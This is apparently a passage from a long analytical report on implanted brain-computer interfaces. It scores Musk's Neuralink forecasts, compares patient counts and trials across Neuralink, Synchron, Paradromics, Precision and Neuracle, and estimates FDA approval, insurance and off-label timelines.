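Pressure to answer the FDA's questions also affected the animal work. Reuters reported that the US Department of Agriculture's inspector general was investigating Neuralink's treatment of animals. Employees had complained that rushed experiments caused unnecessary suffering and deaths among pigs, sheep and monkeys. Federal officials separately investigated the transport of implants that had been removed from monkeys' brains and may have carried dangerous pathogens.

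Neuralink's defenders cite its animal care. Vance visited the primates several times over two years and found that they appeared well cared for and showed no ill effects from the implants. Animal-rights groups had criticised the past treatment of primates at a partner laboratory that ran some of the company's experiments. By December 2022, according to Vance, Neuralink had been running its own animal care for years. Both accounts could be accurate, because Vance would have learned little from his visits about the animals that died in earlier experiments.

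### Musk's forecasts

Musk has made many dated forecasts about Neuralink, and the table scores each against the latest date it allowed. The two from 2017 come from the *Wait But Why* interview, which *Elon Musk Outlines His Mission to Link Human Brains With Computers* (Toh, 2017) dates to 20 April. The latest forecast appears in PC Gamer's *In 2024 Elon Musk predicted that 'hundreds of millions' of people*. *Elon Musk says the first human to get a neural implant* (Grantham-Philips and Ungar, 2024) dates the first human implant to 28 January 2024.

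| Made | Forecast | Outcome | Score | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2017 | A product for severe brain injuries in about 4 years | None on sale by December 2026 | More than 5 years late | Wait But Why |
| April 2017 | Usable by people with no disability in 8 to 10 years | Neuralink has announced no healthy recipient; window closes April 2027 | Almost certain miss | Wait But Why |
| July 2019 | Permission for human trials by the end of 2020 | May 2023 | 29 months late | Reuters |
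| February 2021 | First human trials possibly in 2021 | First implant January 2024 | 25 months late | Reuters |
| December 2021 | First human implants in 2022 | January 2024 | 13 months late | Kahn and Vanian |
| April 2022 | FDA permission for a first implant in 2022 | May 2023 | 5 months late | Reuters |
| November 2022 | FDA permission in spring 2023 | May 2023 | Correct | Reuters |
| November 2022 | First human implant within 6 months | January 2024 | 8 months late | Reuters |
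| 2024 | Hundreds of millions of users within 20 years | More than 30 by November 2026 | Open until 2044 | PC Gamer |

Musk qualified several of these forecasts with phrases such as "if things go well" and "aspirationally", and the 2017 forecast about healthy users explicitly depended on regulators and on results in disabled people. Even so, nearly all the wrong forecasts were too early. For the five such forecasts made between 2019 and 2022, the actual wait was about 1.6 to 3.3 times the longest wait Musk had allowed for.

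The FDA cannot have caused the earliest of these delays, because Neuralink had already missed its 2020 and 2021 targets when it applied in early 2022. The company's one correct forecast came after it had spent months working through the FDA's objections and had a much better idea of what remained to be done.

Others were more cautious from the start. MIT Technology Review's *With Neuralink, Elon Musk Promises Human-to-Human Telepathy. Don’t Believe It* rejected the claim that healthy people could be getting implants within eight to ten years, and so far the article looks right. Ramez Naam, a novelist and technologist whom Urban interviewed, thought it might take 50 years, until around 2067, before people began to get implants for reasons other than disability.

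The 2024 forecast is the most ambitious. If "hundreds of millions" means at least 200 million, Neuralink would have to grow from about 30 users in late 2026 to 200 million in 2044. Its user base would have to double almost 23 times in about 17 and a half years, or once every nine months. Small companies can grow that fast for a while, but Neuralink would have to keep it up until surgeons or robots were performing many millions of brain operations a year.

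## Patient numbers, first clearances and the first pivotal trial, 2024 to 2026

About 130 people have received a long-term implanted BCI since 1998. No common register exists, so this figure is the sum of three counts that should not overlap: 67 people in long-term trials up to 2023, at least 30 who have joined Neuralink's trials since January 2024, and 32 in the main Chinese trial of Neuracle's NEO implant. The estimate leaves out anyone who joined a university trial after 2023 and the first recipients of Paradromics' implant, so the true number is probably somewhat higher.

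Neuralink and Neuracle account for 62 of the 129 people implanted. In about three years, the two companies have implanted almost as many people as the whole field did in the previous 26 years.

### Why published totals differ

The count of 67 covers only long-term trials, while the 80 people Dohle's team found come from published studies of implants for motor impairment. A third review, with wider criteria, included 214 patients. Wider criteria can include people with epilepsy who tried BCI tasks during the week or two they had electrodes on the brain so doctors could locate the source of their seizures. Researchers have learned a lot about decoding from these volunteers, but none of them used a BCI in daily life.

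The double counting that Xing and colleagues warn about can be large. Of the 112 studies in Dohle's review, 71 had one participant, and the other 41 presumably had at least two each. Adding up participants study by study would give at least 153 people (71 + 82), nearly twice the actual total of 80.

Trial registers have the same problem. ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Control of Assistive Devices Via Brain-Computer Interface Technology (CONVOY)* describes a Neuralink study of robotic arms and other assistive devices that takes its participants from PRIME, the company's first US trial. Adding the two enrolments together would count the same people twice. Enrolment can also exceed the number of operations, as it did in SWITCH.

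Some people are hard to classify. Alexander's *Brain-computer interfaces are here but long road ahead* describes a patient with an implant from the German company Cortec. Surgeons placed its electrodes to help the patient recover movement after a stroke, and the patient then used the same hardware to control a computer. Cortec believes this is the first documented case of one implant being used for both purposes. A count of implanted BCIs could reasonably include this patient from the day of surgery, from the first computer session, or not at all.

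### The companies' own counts

The table separates people who live with an implant from those who had an array on or in the brain only during an operation they needed anyway.

| Company | Date of count | Long-term implants | Brief placements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuralink | January 2025 | 3 | – |
| Neuralink | September 2025 | 12 | – |
| Neuralink | January 2026 | 21 | – |
| Neuralink | November 2026 | More than 30 | – |
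| Synchron | Late 2025 | 10, all first-generation | – |
| Neuracle | March 2026 | 32 in the pivotal trial | – |
| Paradromics | 2026 | First recipients | 1, in 2025 |
| Precision Neuroscience | April 2025 | None | 37 |

Neuralink added nine people in the first eight months of the series, a little over one a month, and nine more in the next four months. If "more than 30" means 31 or 32, the pace in 2026 fell back to about one a month, and even 39 would mean only 1.8 a month. So there is no sign yet of the steep growth needed to reach the hundreds of millions of users Musk forecasts. Growth could speed up quickly, because permission to enrol people limits the pace of early trials at least as much as surgical capacity does.

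The same counts give a rough idea of how much experience Neuralink has. Assume that the number of users rose in a straight line between the dates in the table, starting from one in January 2024, that it stood at 30 in November 2026, and that nobody had the implant removed. Multiplying the average number of users in each period by its length in months gives

(2 × 12) + (7.5 × 8) + (16.5 × 4) + (25.5 × 10) = 405 person-months

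or about 34 person-years. BrainGate's safety study had 33.4. Neuralink has therefore probably caught up with 17 years of BrainGate in total implant-days (one person carrying one device for one day), but it got there with twice as many people, each followed for less than half as long. The average is about 1.1 years per person, compared with 2.4 in BrainGate. On the same assumptions only about 16 people have had a Neuralink implant for more than a year, and no more than three have had one for over two years. That is a decent amount of evidence about the surgery and the first months, and very little about year five.

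Besides its early trials in the United States, Canada and Britain, Neuralink has a feasibility study in the United Arab Emirates, which ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *UAE-PRIME* lists as enrolling. In the British study, according to Decentrialz's *GB-PRIME*, investigators will track harm from the device and the procedure for up to 48 months, and will test memory and thinking, depression and anxiety during that time. Those tests could detect some subtler effects that a list of adverse events would miss.

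### Precision's 30-day electrode

Precision Neuroscience has the most patients in the table but no long-term users. In 2025 the FDA cleared the company's film as a cortical electrode for less than 30 days' use. Precision could use the 510(k) route because surgeons have laid simpler cortical electrodes on the brain for decades, to map it before removing a tumour or to find where seizures start.

The 30-day limit keeps Precision's film outside the US regulatory definition of an implant, which is a device meant to stay in the body for 30 days or more. The company did not have to show that the film would last for years or that the brain would tolerate it for that long.

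The film has been used in 37 patients, compared with Synchron's ten, but it typically stayed in place for only part of a single operation. Even if all 37 had kept it for the full 29 days, they would have accumulated 1,073 implant-days, under a tenth of BrainGate's 12,203, and the real total is far smaller. Such placements can show whether surgeons can insert and remove the film safely and how good the signals are on the first day, but not how the film fares over years.

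The clearance gives Precision a product it can sell to hospitals now, which no other company in the table had in 2025. It can earn some revenue and collect recordings from many brains, both of which would help with a later application for a permanent implant. Investors seem to like the plan. The Biotech Times' *Precision Neuroscience appoints Nevro founder Alataris as president* (2026) reports that, after a $250 million funding round, the company hired Konstantinos Alataris and another executive, Katherine Neuenfeldt, to lead commercialisation. Alataris founded Nevro, which sells spinal cord stimulators for chronic pain, so he has already taken one implanted stimulator to market. For a permanent version, Precision would still have to run the long trials that its competitors have already started.

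### Synchron's ten recipients and a faulty lead

COMMAND, Synchron's American trial, ran under the first investigational device exemption that the FDA gave a company for a permanently implanted BCI. Synchron announced in 2023 that enrolment was complete. Six people received the device in COMMAND and four in SWITCH. *Synchron因第二代Stentrode引线性能问题暂停美澳加多中心临床试验患者入组* (虎嗅网, 2026), an article on a Chinese business-news site, reports that one of these ten people has used the device for more than five years, but that all ten together have less than twenty years of use.

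A preprint from September 2025 examined why signal strength varied among the ten people. According to 虎嗅网, the signal was stronger in people whose electrodes covered more of the primary motor cortex. Surgeons had scanned each person's brain beforehand to find the spot most active during attempted movement, but its position did not clearly predict signal strength. The link with coverage is awkward for an endovascular design because the vein limits where a doctor can place the electrodes, whereas a surgeon who opens the skull can shift an array by a centimetre.

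Synchron has tried to make up for a weak signal with software. In May 2025 Apple published a standard that lets an implanted BCI act as an input device for iPhones and iPads. Three months later Synchron showed a COMMAND participant with ALS opening apps, browsing and typing on an iPad without using hands, voice or eyes. The company has also built a chat feature on OpenAI's models that suggests replies. Picking one of four suggested sentences takes one selection, while spelling out a 40-character reply takes about 40. But the words come from the model, and the user may settle for a reply that is only close to what they meant.

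Users of the first-generation Stentrode wear a receiver on the chest, connected by cable to a computer. The second-generation device has fewer electrodes and sends its data by Bluetooth, so it needs neither the receiver nor the cable. Synchron began testing it in a trial with sites in Australia, the United States and Canada.

On 12 November 2026 news broke that Synchron had stopped enrolling people in that trial because of a problem with the wire lead from the stent to the implanted electronics. Synchron said that it had found no safety problem and that the FDA had not asked for the pause. The company was also laying off staff and shrinking its Brooklyn operation while expanding its engineering team in San Diego.

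Synchron has not said how the lead underperformed. The lead carries every signal through the neck, which turns and bends all day, so wear is an obvious possible cause. The bending and pulling tests in the FDA's 2021 guidance are meant to catch this kind of fault. A bad lead could be difficult to replace in someone who already has the device. In sheep, new tissue grew over the stent, and if the same happens in people, a doctor may be unable to remove it.

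The pause also weakens the evidence Synchron already has. Its published safety results all come from the first-generation device, and the version it now wants to develop has different electrodes, different electronics and possibly, after the redesign, a different lead. Some of the experience will carry over, particularly on how patients tolerate a stent in that vein, but most of the reliability data won't.

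In June, Tech Times' *Synchron Brain Implant Targets 2026 Pivotal Trial for First FDA-Approved BCI* (2026) reported that Synchron was preparing a pivotal trial for 2026, with $200 million from its latest funding round, and hoped to file the first premarket approval application for an implanted BCI. The company had discussed with the FDA what the trial should measure. It must now fix the faulty lead and restart enrolment before the trial can begin, so it will almost certainly miss the 2026 date. Synchron has raised $345 million in total and began its US trials well before Neuralink, but the faulty lead has kept it from being the first to reach a US pivotal trial.

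### Paradromics' first long-term users

In 2025 surgeons at the University of Michigan put Paradromics' Connexus array into the brain of a patient who was having epilepsy surgery, recorded from it and removed it, all in about 20 minutes. Later that year the FDA allowed the company to start an early feasibility study of long-term implants in people who have lost the ability to speak. Paradromics moved to long-term use in 2026.

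Speech is a sensible choice for this hardware. The best speech results so far came from the UC Davis participant, who has 256 electrodes, and Connexus has about 420. If Connexus performs as well per electrode, it should at least match the Davis system, without connectors through the skin. Decoding speech in real time takes a lot of computing power outside the body, and on 23 November 2026 Paradromics announced that it would use Nvidia's Holoscan platform, which processes sensor data as it arrives. Synchron had made a similar agreement almost two years earlier.

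None of the recipients has had the implant for a full year, so nobody can yet tell whether its metal wires will outlast polymer threads.

### China approves NEO

On 13 March 2026, China's National Medical Products Administration approved NEO for sale. Neuracle developed it with researchers at Tsinghua University for people who can't use their hands because of a spinal cord injury. A surgeon opens the skull and places eight electrodes on the dura, above the brain areas for hand movement and touch. A coil worn on the head powers the implant and reads its data through the skin. The implant has no battery, which removes at least one common reason for a replacement operation.

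When the user tries to close a hand, the decoder detects the attempt and a robotic glove moves the fingers. The decoder only has to tell "grasp" from "rest", so it can work with eight electrodes outside the dura, which would be hopeless for decoding speech. Each decision carries one bit, so a user who made one every two seconds would send half a bit per second, about a sixth of the rate the UC Davis participant achieved with a cursor. That may be enough for picking up a cup.

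Reports of the approval often called NEO the first "invasive" BCI to reach the market. Some researchers objected because they reserve the word for devices whose electrodes penetrate brain tissue. NEO's electrodes do not pass through the dura, and people who use this definition call such devices semi-invasive or minimally invasive. Under the broader definition, any device that requires surgery is invasive, including NEO, whose users have had their skulls opened and carry the hardware permanently.

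The label hardly matters to most patients, but it affects what the approval shows. A regulator has now accepted a permanent implanted BCI that uses surface electrodes for a simple task. It has not ruled on electrodes that penetrate the cortex, so the approval is only limited encouragement for Neuralink and Paradromics.

Even if none of the 32 people in the pivotal trial suffered permanent harm, the true risk could be as high as 8.9%, by the formula used earlier for BrainGate. A trial of this size is much better at showing benefit. People whose hands have been paralysed for years seldom regain a grasp by themselves, so if most participants can pick things up with the glove but could not before, there are few other explanations. The Chinese regulator evidently thought this evidence was enough for a device that stays outside the dura. The FDA had no part in that decision and might not accept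 a 32-person trial for a US company's penetrating implant.

### LINK, Neuralink's pivotal trial

Neuralink announced on 25 November 2026 that the FDA had approved LINK, which it described as the first pivotal trial of an implantable BCI in the United States. Neuracle had already completed a pivotal trial in China. LINK will enrol adults with severe paralysis from ALS. *Neuralink Wins FDA Approval for First US Pivotal Brain-Implant Trial* (Faisal, 2026) reports that enrolment is open and that Neuralink expects to use several hospitals around the country.

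A comparison with PRIME shows most clearly what is new about LINK. The details of PRIME below come from Syfrah, a website that reproduces entries from the trial register, and from Faisal.

| | PRIME, early feasibility | LINK, pivotal |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | Aged 22 to 75, with ALS or a spinal cord injury | Adults with severe paralysis from ALS |
| Main measure | Adverse events from the device or procedure within 12 months | Safety, and control of digital devices by thought; exact measure undisclosed |
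| Follow-up | Up to 72 months | 24 months, according to one report |
| Healthy volunteers | Not eligible | Not eligible |

PRIME's listed outcomes are all adverse events. Neuralink has published many cursor scores from the trial, but its success did not depend on reaching a particular score. In LINK, the company also has to show that the implant works. Faisal says the focus is on results that make people more independent, such as moving a cursor, typing and operating assistive devices without using muscles. That fits the FDA's advice that a pivotal trial should measure something patients care about.

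The 24-month figure comes from AiSeek's *Neuralink gains FDA approval for first pivotal brain‑computer implant trial* (2026), a machine-written summary, so it warrants some caution. Neither Faisal nor Silverman gives the figure, and both say that Neuralink has not disclosed how long the trial will run. These statements can both be true, because the trial's total length also depends on how long recruitment takes. The main result may also come before a 24-month follow-up ends. PRIME assesses its main measure at 12 months, although investigators follow people for up to six years, and LINK could be set up in the same way.

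Neuralink has not said how many people it will enrol, so the next table covers three possible trial sizes, the first matching NEO's trial. The third column is based on an assumed 75% of participants reaching whatever level of control counts as success. The last column is based on an assumed ALS death rate of one third of survivors each year, because two of the six BrainGate participants with ALS died in the first year.

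| Participants | Highest plausible risk of permanent harm if none occurs | Plausible range for the true success rate | Alive after 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 8.9% | 58–87% | 14 |
| 60 | 4.9% | 63–84% | 27 |
| 100 | 3.0% | 66–82% | 44 |

Even the smallest of these trials could show that the implant helps most people, but none could show that it permanently harms fewer than 1 in 100. Deaths from ALS further weaken the evidence on long-term safety. If 60 people enrolled and only 27 reached the two-year visit, finding no permanent harm among those 27 would still be consistent with a two-year risk of about 10%. The death rate used here is based on six people and could easily be wrong by a factor of two. Neuralink can lower the death rate among participants by choosing people at an earlier stage of the disease, but the trial would then provide less evidence about people in the late stages,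 who have the fewest alternatives.

Silverman notes that the announcement did not include the eligibility rules, which would show the approach the company has taken. In particular, it is unclear whether LINK accepts people on ventilators, whom the FDA's guidance advised companies to consider excluding.

It's also unclear what Neuralink will compare the implant with. Someone who cannot move at all would score zero with a mouse or keyboard, so almost any working implant would do better. But many people with ALS can still move their eyes and can type with an eye tracker, which requires no surgery. The UC Davis participant did better with an eye tracker than with their implant on large targets, but not on small ones. A trial that compared LINK with its users' own eye trackers would be harder to pass and far more useful to patients deciding whether to have the operation.

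A successful trial would support an application to approve the device for people with ALS. That group would not include Neuralink's first participant, Noland Arbaugh, who has a spinal cord injury. Doctors in the United States may use an approved device for other patients on their own judgement, but insurers are often reluctant to pay for this.

PRIME continues alongside LINK. Neuralink recently changed the date it expects to finish collecting PRIME's main data to September 2027. The main measure is taken 12 months after implantation, which suggests that the last person in that group received or will receive an implant no earlier than about September 2026. The FDA has therefore let the pivotal trial begin about ten months before the first trial is due to finish its main safety measurements.

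## How long approval for people with paralysis is likely to take

Now that the FDA has authorised LINK, Neuralink has to enrol participants, follow them for a year or more, analyse the results and apply for permission to sell the implant. The FDA then reviews the application, perhaps with advice from an outside panel. Most patients will also need an insurer to pay. The estimates below assume that Neuralink seeks premarket approval (PMA).

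### The remaining steps

| Step | What has to happen | Likely time |
|---|---|---|
| Enrolment | Hospitals screen volunteers, and surgeons operate on all of them | 12–24 months |
| Follow-up | The last participant reaches the visit that supplies the main result | 12–24 months |
| Analysis and submission | The company checks the data and completes its application | 3–6 months |
| FDA review | The FDA examines the evidence, the factory and the label, and may consult a panel | 6–12 months |
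| Insurance coverage | Medicare and private insurers decide whether to pay | 6 months to several years after approval |

Neuralink has lately implanted about one person a month across all its trials, so it would have to speed up to complete enrolment in 12 months. A 60-person trial would need five operations a month to enrol everyone in one year, or 2.5 a month to do so in two years. A trial the size of NEO's, with 32 people, would need 2.7 a month for one year or 1.3 a month for two. Neuralink plans to use several hospitals, so a faster pace is plausible, but 12 months looks optimistic for a trial much larger than NEO's.

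The FDA aims to decide 90% of PMA applications within 180 days, or within 320 days if an advisory panel meets. These limits exclude the time a company takes to answer a major request for more information, which can be 180 days, or 360 with an extension. Including that time, the agency aims for an average of about 290 calendar days, or nine and a half months, so a six-month review would be fast.

The FDA often calls an advisory panel to review the first device of its kind. The panel's outside specialists hear from the company, FDA staff and members of the public, then vote on whether the device is safe, whether it works and whether the benefits outweigh the risks. The FDA usually agrees with the panel but doesn't have to.

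A company can save time by submitting the laboratory and manufacturing sections of its application while the trial is still running, but it can lose that time if inspectors find problems with its factory or records. AiSeek reports that an FDA inspection found record-keeping and quality-management deficiencies at Neuralink's animal facility in California, but none at its Texas site.

### What counts as benefit

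Researchers can easily measure how fast someone moves a cursor, but they have had little practice at the much harder task of measuring how much an implant improves that person's life. In Dohle and colleagues' review, only 20 of 112 studies (17.9%) measured a clinical outcome, and they used 20 different measures between them. Accuracy was measured in 83 of the 112. The FDA has called scores like these "lab-tests", as opposed to assessments of how a person functions in the real world.

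The usual questionnaires about daily living don't fit BCI users well. They separate basic activities, such as washing and dressing, from "instrumental" ones, such as shopping and managing money, and are traditionally based on the assumption that anyone who can do the second kind can also do the first. But someone who uses an implant to manage a bank account and order groceries still can't wash without help, and may score near the bottom of the scale.

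In *Development of a novel clinical outcome assessment* (2025), Sawyer, Brannigan and colleagues tried to solve this with a scale consisting only of instrumental activities that people can do on a digital device. They collected 1,250 items from existing questionnaires and reduced them to 42. Twelve patients and caregivers with experience of severe paralysis suggested another 152, which the team reduced to 41. After merging the lists, collecting ratings and holding focus groups, they had 37 items covering nine areas of life. The scale still needs pilot testing, a scoring method and evidence of how large a change must be to matter to users.

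A competing proposal is to measure "digital motor output", meaning how reliably a device turns an intention to move into a digital signal such as a click. This would allow a fair comparison between a Stentrode and a Neuralink implant, whatever software each ran. But it is close to being another laboratory test, and Dohle and colleagues doubt that it suits implants that synthesise speech directly. *A Unified Framework of Functional Clinical Outcomes for Implantable Motor Brain–Computer Interfaces* (2026) proposes a framework that ranges from these outputs to "critical digital activities".

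Researchers were still working on the problem when the FDA authorised LINK. According to BCI Marketplace's *Clinical Outcome Assessment for AT & BCI*, a study that began in January 2026 is developing a standard way to compare BCIs with other assistive technology. For *Clinical evaluation of communication brain computer interfaces in amyotrophic lateral sclerosis* (2026), Melby, Asok Kumar and colleagues searched 13,620 articles, found 21 potentially relevant measures and interviewed 15 experts. They also convened a seven-person panel, which included themselves and concluded that no measure was usable without modification and that figures such as characters per minute suited research better than clinical assessment. The team included staff of the electrode maker Blackrock and excluded interviewees who disapproved of BCIs for ALS, so this criticism did not come from people hostile to the technology.

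Neuralink has not disclosed LINK's main measure, but it may have privately agreed on it with the FDA, which would remove much of the risk that reviewers decide the trial measured the wrong thing. If they did decide that and asked for another trial, it would add almost three years even if every step went quickly.

### Participants who get worse during the trial

ALS makes benefit harder to measure because participants lose abilities during the trial. Suppose a woman scores 50 out of 100 for digital independence when she enrols, using an eye tracker. A year later she scores 50 with the implant, but her eye control has deteriorated and she would score only 20 without the implant. A before-and-after comparison would show no benefit, even though the implant is adding 30 points to her score.

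Melby and colleagues suggest repeatedly comparing the implant with the best non-BCI alternative, or adjusting for the normal course of the disease. Repeated comparison seems better for LINK, because ALS progresses so differently between people that an average course may predict an individual's decline badly. However, the extra testing takes up participants' time.

Some participants will die before the main assessment. At the death rate assumed earlier, one third of survivors a year, 40 of 60 people enrolled would be alive after 12 months. If 32 of them could use the implant well, the success rate would be 80% among survivors but 53% among everyone enrolled. The company and the FDA need to agree on which rate to use before anyone sees the results.

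Average life expectancy in ALS is 20 to 48 months from onset, according to Melby and colleagues. Someone who enrols 18 months after onset would reach a 24-month visit 42 months after onset, and many participants would not live that long. Between 30% and 75% of people with ALS also develop some cognitive decline, which could make it harder to learn the system or answer a questionnaire. These are good reasons to measure the main benefit at 12 months or earlier and use the second year mainly to assess safety. A trial of people with stable spinal cord injuries would avoid most of these difficulties, but its results would not be direct evidence about ALS.

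### How long NeuroPace and Argus II took

Two implants that the FDA approved in 2013 provide a check on these assumptions. One is NeuroPace's responsive neurostimulator (RNS) for epilepsy, described earlier. The other is Second Sight's Argus II, which sent images from a camera to electrodes on the retinas of people blinded by retinitis pigmentosa, an inherited disease.

| Stage | NeuroPace RNS | Argus II |
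|---|---|---|
| Supporting trial begins | December 2005, after a first trial in 2004 | June 2007 |
| Enrolment ends | November 2008 | August 2009 |
| Company applies to the FDA | Mid-2010 | 2011 |
| Advisory panel meets | February 2013 | September 2012 |
| FDA decision | November 2013, PMA | February 2013, humanitarian exemption |
| Supporting trial to decision | 7 years 11 months | 5 years 8 months |

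NeuroPace took almost three years to enrol its pivotal trial and then waited about 40 months for the FDA's decision. Surgeons implanted 191 people, and the device stimulated only about half of them during the blinded part of the trial. Seizures fell by 38% in the treated group and 17% in the control group, a small enough difference to leave reviewers plenty to argue about. A BCI that lets someone type who otherwise couldn't would have a much more obvious effect, and FDA reviews are faster now than they were in 2010. LINK should therefore take less time, but enrolment or review could still each add a delay of a year or more.

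How well Argus II appeared to work depended heavily on the measure. Researchers tested about 30 participants with the device on and off. With it on, 96% were better at locating a square on a screen and 57% at judging the direction of a moving line, but only 23% at telling the orientation of stripes. No validated scale existed for such poor vision, so Second Sight also had to develop one, based on specialists' observations of participants doing everyday tasks.

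Second Sight stopped making Argus II in 2019, six years after the FDA approved it, and laid off most of its staff in 2020. The device cost roughly $150,000, and about 350 people worldwide received one.

### The approval date

The estimate is a sum:

approval date = November 2026 + enrolment + follow-up + preparation and review

| | Fast | Middle | Slow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enrolment | 12 months | 18 months | 24 months |
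| Follow-up | 12 months | 18 months | 24 months |
| Preparation and review | 9 months | 13.5 months | 18 months |
| Total | 33 months | 49.5 months | 66 months |
| Approval | August 2029 | About January 2031 | May 2032 |

The sum counts follow-up from the date the last participant receives an implant. It assumes that LINK succeeds, that Neuralink doesn't have to stop and redesign the hardware, and that the FDA doesn't require another trial. Synchron's faulty lead shows that the second assumption can fail. A nine-month pause would add nine months to each column.

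Both older implants took longer than the slow case. At Argus II's pace, approval would come in July 2032, and at NeuroPace's pace, in October 2034. Two devices are a small sample, and neither had the help now available through Breakthrough designation. Still, based on them, August 2029 seems close to the best case, and approval seems more likely after May 2032 than before August 2029.

An implant for people with ALS might qualify for a humanitarian exemption, because about 5,000 Americans are diagnosed each year and the limit is 8,000. The FDA decides such applications faster than a PMA, but the trial would still take most of the total time.

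Approval of another company's implant would also count, and it could come first. But Synchron and Paradromics have yet to begin a US pivotal trial, so neither is likely to win approval sooner than Neuralink would in its fast case.

### Who will pay

Approval lets a company sell an implant, but it doesn't oblige insurers to pay for it. The most important insurer is Medicare, the US public program for older and disabled people. People with ALS can join as soon as their federal disability benefits begin, while most other disabled people have to wait another 24 months. Medicare covers treatment that it considers "reasonable and necessary", which is a different test from the FDA's, so an approved device can still lack the evidence on daily function that an insurer wants.

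Sexton and colleagues at Stanford University (2023) studied 64 new medical technologies and estimated a median of 5.7 years from FDA authorisation to even nominal Medicare coverage. Under a newer programme for Breakthrough devices, Medicare aims to finish a national coverage decision within six months of authorisation, but it expects to accept only about five devices a year. If Neuralink's device were accepted and Medicare met its target, coverage would begin around February 2030 in the fast case and November 2032 in the slow one.

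Neuralink already has a Breakthrough designation for severe speech impairment, according to *Neuralink targets $1bn revenue by 2031* (Law, 2025). LINK tests control of digital devices, so it's unclear whether that designation covers the use for which Neuralink will seek approval.

Extra payments to hospitals can start sooner. Medicare began paying a supplement for Argus II about eight months after approval and for the RNS after about eleven. The RNS supplement covered up to half of the roughly $37,000 price, and hospitals had to cover the rest from their normal payment for the operation.

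### Neuralink's plan for 20,000 operations a year

Neuralink has told investors to expect much faster progress. Choudhury reported for Reuters in July 2025, citing investor documents seen by Bloomberg, that the company expected approval of Telepathy, its implant for controlling computers, by 2029, and would then perform 2,000 operations a year. It planned to reach 10,000 a year by 2030 and 20,000 a year by 2031. It also planned to launch Blindsight, an implant meant to restore vision, in 2030.

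Law describes the last figure as 20,000 people in total by 2031, but the revenue projections fit 20,000 operations a year better. The projections are based on $50,000 per operation, and 20,000 operations at that price would bring in the $1 billion that Neuralink forecasts for a single year. By 2031 the company expects to sell three products, including Deep, for tremor and Parkinson's disease, so the 20,000 is not a forecast for paralysis alone.

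Approval by the end of 2029 would have to come within 37 months of LINK's authorisation, which allows only four months of delay beyond the fast case. If each of the three durations is equally likely to fall anywhere in its range, independently of the others, the chance of approval by then is under 1%. Fixing follow-up at 12 months raises it to about 7%. Both figures depend heavily on the ranges.

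The planned growth is even harder to believe. At the 2026 pace of about 12 operations a year, Neuralink would need

- 2,000 ÷ 12 ≈ 167 times as many in 2029, or growth of 5.5 times a year for three years
- 20,000 ÷ 12 ≈ 1,667 times as many in 2031, or growth of 4.4 times a year for five years.

The true 2026 pace may have been nearer 22 a year, but even then the second target would still require the pace to almost quadruple every year. The growth also could not be smooth, because Neuralink can operate only on trial participants until the FDA approves the implant. In the middle case, approval would come in January 2031, making that year Telepathy's first on sale.

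About 3,000 people had received NeuroPace's device by early 2021, a little over seven years after its approval, or roughly 400 a year on average. Neuralink's first target is five times that rate. Surgeons worldwide had implanted roughly 200,000 deep brain stimulators by about 2020, after more than three decades, and Neuralink's 2031 target is a tenth of that total every year.

Demand could also be a limit. Melby and colleagues estimate that 25,000 Americans are living with ALS. Operating on 2,000 of them a year would mean treating 8%, including many who can still speak and use their hands. Neuralink would probably need approval for spinal cord injury as well, and LINK doesn't test the implant in that group.

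Neuralink's best argument is that its robot could make the operation quick and repeatable, which would ease a constraint that NeuroPace faced. Neuralink plans to have five large clinics by 2031. If they performed all 20,000 operations a year, each clinic would have to do 4,000, or 16 every working day.

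## From an approved medical implant to elective use in healthy people

If the FDA approves an implant for people with ALS, some healthy people will want one too. They would be asking a surgeon to open a healthy skull, and a regulator to allow it, for an ability they may already have in another form.

### Why an enhancement implant needs FDA permission

A company can't avoid FDA regulation by calling its implant a consumer product. Under the U.S. Code's *Definitions; generally*, an implant counts as a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose or treat disease, or if it is "intended to affect the structure or any function of the body", whether or not the user has a disease. The FDA regulates breast implants and injectable wrinkle fillers on this basis.

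A maker would have a weak argument that an implant which only records brain signals does not affect any function of the body. A surgeon has to put hardware through the skull, and the implant's purpose is to let a person act without using muscles. The FDA leaves many low-risk wellness products alone, but that policy excludes anything implanted.

Testing the implant in healthy volunteers would therefore require an investigational device exemption (IDE). The test in the eCFR's *FDA action on applications* is the same as for patients. Roughly, a trial has to satisfy

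risk to participants < benefit to participants + value of the knowledge

Nobody puts numbers into this, but it shows why the risk is harder to justify for healthy participants. The first term on the right can be large for a paralysed participant but is close to zero for a healthy one, so the knowledge has to justify almost all of the healthy participant's risk.

That is not impossible. The FDA's *Factors to Consider When Making Benefit-Risk Determinations* (2017) allows trials that don't directly benefit participants, as long as the consent process tells them so, and it counts benefits to other people. Reviewers may also consider how much risk volunteers are willing to accept, but a volunteer's consent does not oblige the agency to agree. Reviewers also look at the condition being treated and the alternatives, and a healthy volunteer has no condition to treat and can use their hands instead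 of an implant.

It's also hard to say what researchers would learn only from healthy people. Patients can show how long electrodes last and how well decoders work. Paralysed participants can't show whether electrodes in the hand area weaken a working hand, but it's awkward to recruit healthy people to find out, because that would mean putting a good hand at risk. Researchers can get part of the answer from people with epilepsy, who often have working hands and temporary electrodes that they need anyway.

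### Off-label use

Once a device is on the market, US doctors may use it for purposes the FDA has not approved, and this off-label use is common. Congress has barred the FDA from interfering when a practitioner uses a legally marketed device on a patient for "any condition or disease". A healthy person has neither, so it's debatable whether this protection would cover a purely elective brain implant. The case for coverage would be much stronger for someone with a repetitive strain injury, and the first off-label users may well be people with a minor diagnosis who mainly want the abilities the implant provides.

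The company, however, may not promote the unapproved use, because the FDA would treat that as selling the device for a new purpose without permission. This ban has limits. In 2012 a federal appeals court overturned a drug salesman's conviction because it rested on truthful speech about a lawful off-label use. Under FDA rules in force since 2021, a product also does not acquire a new intended use merely because the company knows how doctors use it.

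These protections would help a BCI company less than they help a drug company. A doctor who prescribes a pill off-label needs nothing else from its maker. A surgeon implanting Neuralink's device off-label would need the company's robot, and the patient would need its software and probably its staff to fit the decoder, so the company would be doing far more than knowing about the use. The FDA can also restrict a device's distribution as a condition of approval, for example to trained surgeons at listed hospitals. Those hospitals would have to satisfy their own lawyers and insurers too.

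So off-label surgery could produce a healthy recipient soon after approval, but it is unlikely to produce many without the manufacturer's help.

### Europe and China

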